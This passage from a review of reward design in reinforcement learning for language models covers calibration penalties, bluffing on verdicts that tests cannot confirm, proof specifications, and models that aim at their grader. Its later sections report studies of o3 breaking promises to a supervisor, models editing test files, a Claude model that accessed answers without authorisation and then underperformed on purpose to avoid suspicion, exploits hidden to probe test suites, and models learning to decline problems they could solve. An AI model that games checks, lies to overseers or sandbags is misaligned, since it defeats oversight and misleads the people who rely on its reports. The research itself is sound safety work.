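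Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $v$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R=v-(q-v)^2.$$

If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly, and when it does, answers more likely to be right earn more on average.

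They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose supporting documents were sometimes missing. Accuracy was 63.0% with the plain correctness reward and 62.1% with the new reward. On these questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.53 before training and fell to 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the new one. On other datasets, the plain reward widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward cut it to 0.21.

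This remains a fixed checker, because a program computes the whole reward from the stored answer and the stated number. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that during training the model learns only from the confidence values it states in its sampled responses. If it says "95%" every time, training cannot compare the rewards for different confidence values.

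### Paying for a verdict that no test can confirm

Some honest answers are hard to check, and a model can always give a dishonest one instead. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model says the program is buggy, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run that input. Tests cannot confirm that a program is correct, so any reward for answering "correct" also goes to a model that gives this answer about a program whose bug the tests miss.

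In their experiments, "correct" always earned $b$, and "buggy" earned $r$ if the failing input worked. On a buggy program, the bluff earns $b$ for certain. An honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the model's success rate at finding failing inputs. Training should then favour honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One of the code models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so rewarding the two verdicts equally would favour bluffing.

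Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings that covered logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above it ended in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Below it, most runs collapsed, but some close to the threshold recovered. In four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. Training had made the honest attempts succeed more often, which raised $p$ before bluffs fully replaced them. When the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, all four runs collapsed. Real checking therefore helps in a way that the average reward does not show, because it rewards the model for getting better at the honest answer.

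The models that collapsed on the logic puzzles still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, but their outputs no longer reflected it. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the models' internal activations before training still separated the two kinds well.

Increasing the reward for honesty can make models less likely to call correct programs correct. When the ratio was 3, two code models did so for only 45% and 52% of them, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they stayed close to their starting levels.

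The same trade-off limits penalties for wrong answers. In the school mathematics experiments, "I don't know" was the safe reply. The model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, and with a penalty of roughly nine points it learned to decline nearly all of them. A nine-point penalty corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, so some of this caution was correct under the scoring rule. But the model presumably knew the answers to many of the easier problems, and it learned to decline those too.

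### Style, language and countable instructions

Unit tests reward a readable program and an unreadable one equally if both work. Stroebl and colleagues, who mainly studied wrong programs that pass their tests, found that those programs also followed coding conventions less closely than correct ones. Poor code quality was also one reason maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that passed the tests. Because tests don't score style directly, a model's style after training depends mostly on how it wrote before and on which traits happen to accompany passing.

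R1-Zero shows such a side effect. It was rewarded only for right answers and the required format, and it came to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard for people to follow. For R1, DeepSeek added another programmatic reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because readers prefer reasoning in one language. Mixing languages may have helped the model a little, in which case the answer reward encouraged it.

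When an instruction has countable parts, the checker measures the less important half of the request. The constraint functions in *Tülu 3* can check, for example, how many paragraphs a response has or whether it contains a keyword. Suppose a user asks for advice about a lease in exactly three paragraphs. The checker would pass three vague sentences on separate lines and fail excellent advice in four paragraphs. If the advice is hard to fit into three paragraphs, the reward favours leaving some of it out.

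The Tülu team had two protections against this. Its policy had already been trained on preferences, and the KL penalty kept it near that starting point. Both limit how far the policy moves, but neither makes the constraint function's output depend on the advice.

Evidence on how training affects instruction-following is mixed. Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which models followed instructions less faithfully after training that emphasised long reasoning or purely checkable results. They also cite IFBench, a test with 58 constraints that differ from those usually used in training. Models tended to overfit to a small set of familiar constraints and struggled with new ones, but RLVR improved their performance on the new ones too. Training against a checker can therefore teach models to comply precisely with rules beyond those they were trained on. But a developer who tracks only the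 share of constraints satisfied will not know whether the rest of the answer stays good.

### What people must still read when a proof passes

Formal proof is the best case for a fixed checker, because a valid proof leaves much less unmeasured. An unsound step cannot pass, so a correct result reached by a wrong argument gets no reward. Bluffing gets no reward either, because any guess that passes the checker is a valid proof. People can skip the argument and read only the theorem's statement, so the specification gap shrinks to whether that statement matches what they meant.

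Lean's verified kernel, con-leche, is an example from 2026. Someone deciding whether to trust it needs to understand the theorem and notice that it does not cover the compiler and other software the kernel runs on, but they do not need to follow Claude's consistency proof. If they took the theorem to mean that no installation of Lean could ever accept a false proof, they would be relying on something nobody had proved.

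A misstatement can be as small as one missing word. Fermat's last theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if the formal version omits "positive", $0^3+1^3=1^3$ refutes it. A system rewarded for proving or disproving statements would receive full reward for that refutation. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

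Specifications for software can fail in the same way. The theorem that a function always returns a sorted list holds even if the function always returns an empty list. Whoever writes the specification has to add that the output contains the same items as the input. Even then, the theorem doesn't cover how long the function takes or whether colleagues can maintain it.

How much this narrowing helps depends on who writes the statement and how hard it is to read. A famous conjecture may take one line, which many mathematicians will examine, while a specification for a large program may be long enough to contain mistakes. If the policy also translates the problem into formal language, it can earn the reward by stating and proving an easier theorem. A proof checker cannot detect the substitution because the original problem is not part of its input.

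### Combining the checker with other rewards

Developers can reply that they never meant the checker to measure everything they wanted. An answer matcher measures correctness, and other rewards can cover style, honesty and helpfulness. This reply has some merit, because where the checker scores passing responses equally, a second reward can favor some of them without lowering the first. Damani and colleagues greatly improved calibration while losing less than one point of accuracy. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and is sufficient to reach it, both measures improved and accuracy held steady.

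Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer reward with a learned one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote marking criteria for each problem, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. After they trained the problem-solving model on this score, the share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50.

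A learned scorer, however, brings the risk of reward-model exploitation. Even among solutions that the scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound. Mang and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, and they warn that a fixed scorer may undervalue new kinds of valid reasoning as the policy improves. The training also moved some errors elsewhere. Solutions became longer, and slips that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 cases to 118. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar tendency in small models, where rewarding steps produced reasoning chains further from the reference length than rewarding outcomes did.

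Keeping every term programmatic avoids the learned scorer but not the problem of weighing one term against another. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, varied the weight on the confidence term in Damani and colleagues' formula. If they double the penalty, the best expected reward for an honest attempt changes from $p^2$ to

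$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so on hard questions it is the better choice. A penalty based on logarithms has the same flaw with a higher threshold, at about 65%.

The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with each reward. The first three columns cover questions with some supporting documents removed, and the last covers the easier problems in a mathematics dataset.

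| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions | Easier mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness with the original confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, which resembles honest doubt even though the same model could have solved about half of the easier mathematics problems. The incentive to answer this way applies only to questions that the model would probably get wrong, so the complete collapse in mathematics suggests that the habit spread from hard problems to easier ones. On another mathematics dataset, doubling the penalty had almost no effect, perhaps because the model already solved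 most of the problems. The checker compared every answer in these experiments with a stored solution, and the fault lay in how the designers had combined two reasonable measures.

Tan and colleagues also prove which combinations are safe. Roughly, the expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence is accurate, and must never fall as the model becomes more likely to be right. Such a proof is possible because both terms depend on whether the answer is correct, which is well defined. Nobody has a comparable condition for rewards that add helpfulness or good style to correctness.

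A common safeguard is to count the second reward only when a response passes the checker, so that a wrong answer cannot beat a right one by scoring well on it. This protects correctness but not the second measure, since passing responses still compete on it. Suppose the reward for a passing response is $1+0.01\,h$, where $h$ is a learned helpfulness score. If all 16 responses to a prompt pass, DeepSeek's formula removes the shared 1 when it subtracts the mean and cancels the 0.01 when it divides by the standard deviation. Differences in $h$ then produce the same advantages as they would with a weight of 1, so on prompts the model has mastered, the update depends entirely on the learned score.

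Some training methods, including those of Tan and colleagues and of Bottman and Oblomkov, leave out the division, so a small weight stays small. Another way to limit the pressure is to apply the learned reward only briefly, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference rewards, but this also limits how much training can improve the qualities that only those rewards measure.

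## Models that aim at the grader

A policy could show almost every failure described so far without representing the checker. Adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense requires an agent that uses what it knows about the proxy to pursue a goal. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that some newer models are strong enough.

### Where the agent's goal comes from

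Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure adversarial misalignment if the agent's goal predates the regulator's incentive, and a cobra effect if the incentive changed that goal. Cobra effects also differ in how the agent raises the metric. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. Before the bounty on dead cobras, nobody bred cobras for cash, so the number of dead snakes was a fair measure of hunting. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects harder on the metric, which makes regressional or extremal errors worse. A programming agent produces a normal cobra effect if it rewrites its tests, and a non-causal one if it works out which cases the tests omit and handles only the cases they include.

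The cobra effect is the closer match for reward training. A model fresh from pretraining has no obvious goal of passing unit tests, so if it later pursues passes for their own sake, training is the likely cause. The analogy is imperfect because the bounty motivated breeders who already wanted money. A reward in reinforcement learning is only a number that determines how the model's parameters change, and it need not give the model a goal of scoring well.

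Adversarial misalignment could also arise in training. A model with its own objective might score well to keep developers from changing that objective.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

A model that aims at the grader behaves the same as one that aims at the task as long as the grader rewards what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore made the grader's rewards conflict with what people want in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both models that value approval for itself and models that use it to protect another goal, so the test cannot distinguish a cobra effect from adversarial misalignment.

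The team fine-tuned models on invented memos, articles and style guides that presented the preferences of graders and users as facts. For example, one copy of a model might train on documents reporting that OpenAI's automated code grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy would train on documents reporting the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, which described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that the copies could not just imitate an example. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models may recognise the statement as a test. One model in the study sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

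The measure compares the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of outputs with a feature $f$, such as comprehensions. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the opposing party $D$ prefers its alternative. In the second term, these preferences are swapped. If the copy in the first term uses comprehensions in 80% of its outputs and the copy in the second uses them in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model's outputs match the grader's preference more often, and a model that follows users' preferences over the grader's has a negative gap.

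The team needed an opposing party because its early experiments with only one party failed. In those experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership also adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three coding style issues and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

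The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

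| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task changed little. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty almost ended the lying. Both sets lowered the early version's rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

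In one transcript, which the team chose as an example, the late version recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, it makes the promise and breaks it.

### Controls and a failed replication

To check the method, the team trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three coding tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned that way too, and the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

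The rise in o3's gap has other possible explanations. The late version mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, so it may have remembered them better. When the team counted only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997 against each opposing party. But on each of the ten tests added for o3, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's outputs. The rise also persisted among outputs with reasoning of similar length.

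The trend varied across tests. In a coding task built around ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17. All four versions came from the same run, so the study can't show how often such runs have this effect.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to find the effect in another model, did not find it. This course project applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result may reflect badly chosen documents or training settings, since they had to adjust their own many times. The result is still a reason not to assume that training on checkers automatically produces reward-seeking.

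*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a finding that about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model remarked that it was being evaluated. Helff and colleagues compared the same two models and counted no shortcuts before the extra training and 13 after it. Noticing a test helps a model aim at the grader, but it can also notice one without changing its behaviour.

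Reasoning about graders appears in other companies' models too. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading in those episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the training reward. The representation therefore contributed to the score, though possibly by helping the model understand what the task required.

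### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a general framework, trait selection decomposition, that describes in measurable quantities the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

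The covariance rule for qualities a checker ignores should also apply to reward-seeking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a version of this rule, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a small artificial policy, a trait that was correlated with the reward became more common even though it was not part of the reward function, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A trait that no response displayed could not spread. Reward-seeking should therefore grow if the policy sometimes reasons about its grader and such reasoning tends to precede high rewards.

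Variety in the training environments matters because it reduces how much training any narrow trick receives. In a run of 10,000 updates, a trick that works in only one environment gets about 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments and about 10 if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader checks could benefit from all 10,000 in either case. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate even when it starts out very rare, but the rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. This relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Li and colleagues' multiplication task showed a similar pattern, with a wrong answer that passed on every prompt doing better than one that passed on a single prompt.

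Doing the task as intended also works everywhere. Where the checker is right, both strategies can earn full reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Where the checker accepts an easier wrong answer, a policy that looks for what passes has an advantage. An accurate checker reduces that advantage, as an equally accurate learned grader would. But checkers also make it easier to train on a wide variety of problems, because a program can generate and score new ones without anyone judging the answers. This variety could encourage reward-seeking in RLVR even as the checker's accuracy could discourage it, and the toy models don't show which effect is larger.

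### Cheating that spreads beyond the tests

Learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute summarise it as finding that models that discovered reward hacks while training on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. Golechha and colleagues rebuilt both versions of the study, one using prompts and the other using fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They also released their code, so researchers outside Anthropic can now study the effect.

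Højmark and colleagues suggest that models trained this way come to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. If so, allowing the exploit should help. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that it may use the exploit, so that using it is no longer disobedience. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy. They cite 2026 work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

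Their own study extends the 2025 result to a case where the grader was certainly a program. Redwood Research had trained two models with RLVR on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing parties. The gap rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so what the models had learned extended to a style choice unrelated to the original exploit.

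This is the most direct evidence that training against a fixed checker can produce a model that aims at its grader. The trained models were compared with their untrained originals, so the result doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of RLVR itself. A comparison with a model trained on the same tasks with the test files locked would show how much of the increase came from each.

If cheating is the main cause of harm beyond the task, some accepted errors do more of that harm than others. A model that rewrites the tests has acted directly on the grader, whereas one that passes because of an off-by-one bug has done nothing it could recognise as an exploit. Blocking test rewriting would then matter more than its share of the accepted errors suggests.

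### Resisting a model that wants to score well

Developers who suspect that a model is aiming at the grader have good reason to prefer a programmatic checker, because they can read its rule and work out in advance what such a model would do. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, calls this pre-gaming and recommends it before attaching rewards to a metric. A learned grader has no rule to read, though developers can still search for responses that it overrates.

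A persuasive report also cannot sway a program that runs code or compares numbers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour and rewarded it for its reports, at first scoring each investigation separately. Across the two rewards they tried, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but they also had to add harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

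A fixed checker also prevents the policy from influencing its grader's training during a run. Developers who retrain a reward model mid-run usually use judgements of the policy's own responses, so a model with long-term goals could in principle choose responses that shape its future grader. Between runs, however, engineers still patch a fixed checker in response to what they see. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

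These advantages limit what a reward-seeking model can get from the grader, but they do not change its motive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that even with a perfect grader, a model could go wrong when nothing is grading it. Training against its bad behaviour may teach it only what the grader rewards in the cases it was trained on. A low rate of cheating, such as the 0.8% that Gray Swan recorded for GPT-6.2 Astra, does not rule out a reward-seeking motive, because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it expects good behaviour to score well.

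No experiment described here tests whether checkers and learned graders differ in how much reward-seeking they cause. The o3 study compared stages of a single run, and Redwood had no comparable models trained on a learned reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human preferences may be most aware of what is rewarded during conversation, while a model trained on checkers may be most aware of it when writing code. If that is right, the type of grader affects where reward-seeking appears as well as how much occurs.

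### Predictable targets

The main argument against a fixed checker is that a model can easily learn and exploit a simple, constant rule. Højmark and colleagues tested models on coding tasks partly because these tasks give such clear cues about grading. Unit tests are often visible, and a model trained on thousands of tasks can reasonably predict that passing them determines its reward. A frozen reward model is just as constant during a run, but its mistakes are irregular and hard to describe, so the checker's disadvantage comes more from being simple than from being fixed.

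Manheim advises institutions against relying on simple, public rules. If a teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, the students will move to the front. Seating stays informative for longer if the teacher keeps the rule secret. Manheim therefore suggests keeping some metrics secret, choosing some of the weights at random or after the work is finished, and combining several measures. When applied to people, these methods reduce fairness, trust and motivation. Those problems hardly arise in a training run, so the advice seems better suited to models than to employees.

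Secrecy, however, works poorly in training. Manheim warns that participants gradually infer a secret metric from the rewards they receive, and that such a metric works best if the organisation uses it once and then changes it. Reinforcement learning involves millions of rewards, and every update carries information about the hidden rule even if the model never sees the tests. An agent may also deliberately seek information about the tests. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

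Randomisation helps only if the stakes are right. Suppose that an exploit fools nine of a checker's ten hidden tests, and the checker runs one of the ten at random. The exploit then earns 0.9 on average. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, it still pays three times as well as honesty. Deducting $L$ points for each exploit caught changes its average reward to

$$0.9-0.1L,$$

which falls below 0.3 only when $L$ is greater than 6. The checker also has to distinguish an exploit from an honest failure. If it deducted the same penalty for both, honest attempts would lose more, because they fail far more often.

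Combining measures makes a metric harder to game, but according to Manheim it also makes the gaming harder for designers to foresee. Adding human judgement catches faults that rules miss, but brings back the incentive to win the judge's favour. Manheim suggests rewarding any result that meets a sufficient standard, instead of rewarding the maximum. This suits checkers better than the other two approaches because a pass-or-fail reward already works this way.

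Developers can follow much of this advice and still use a fixed checker. The checker can draw its tests from a large hidden pool, or generate new ones for each attempt, using a rule that nobody changes during the run. This makes it less predictable whether an exploit will pass, but a fully correct answer will pass whichever tests the checker uses, as long as the tests are sound.
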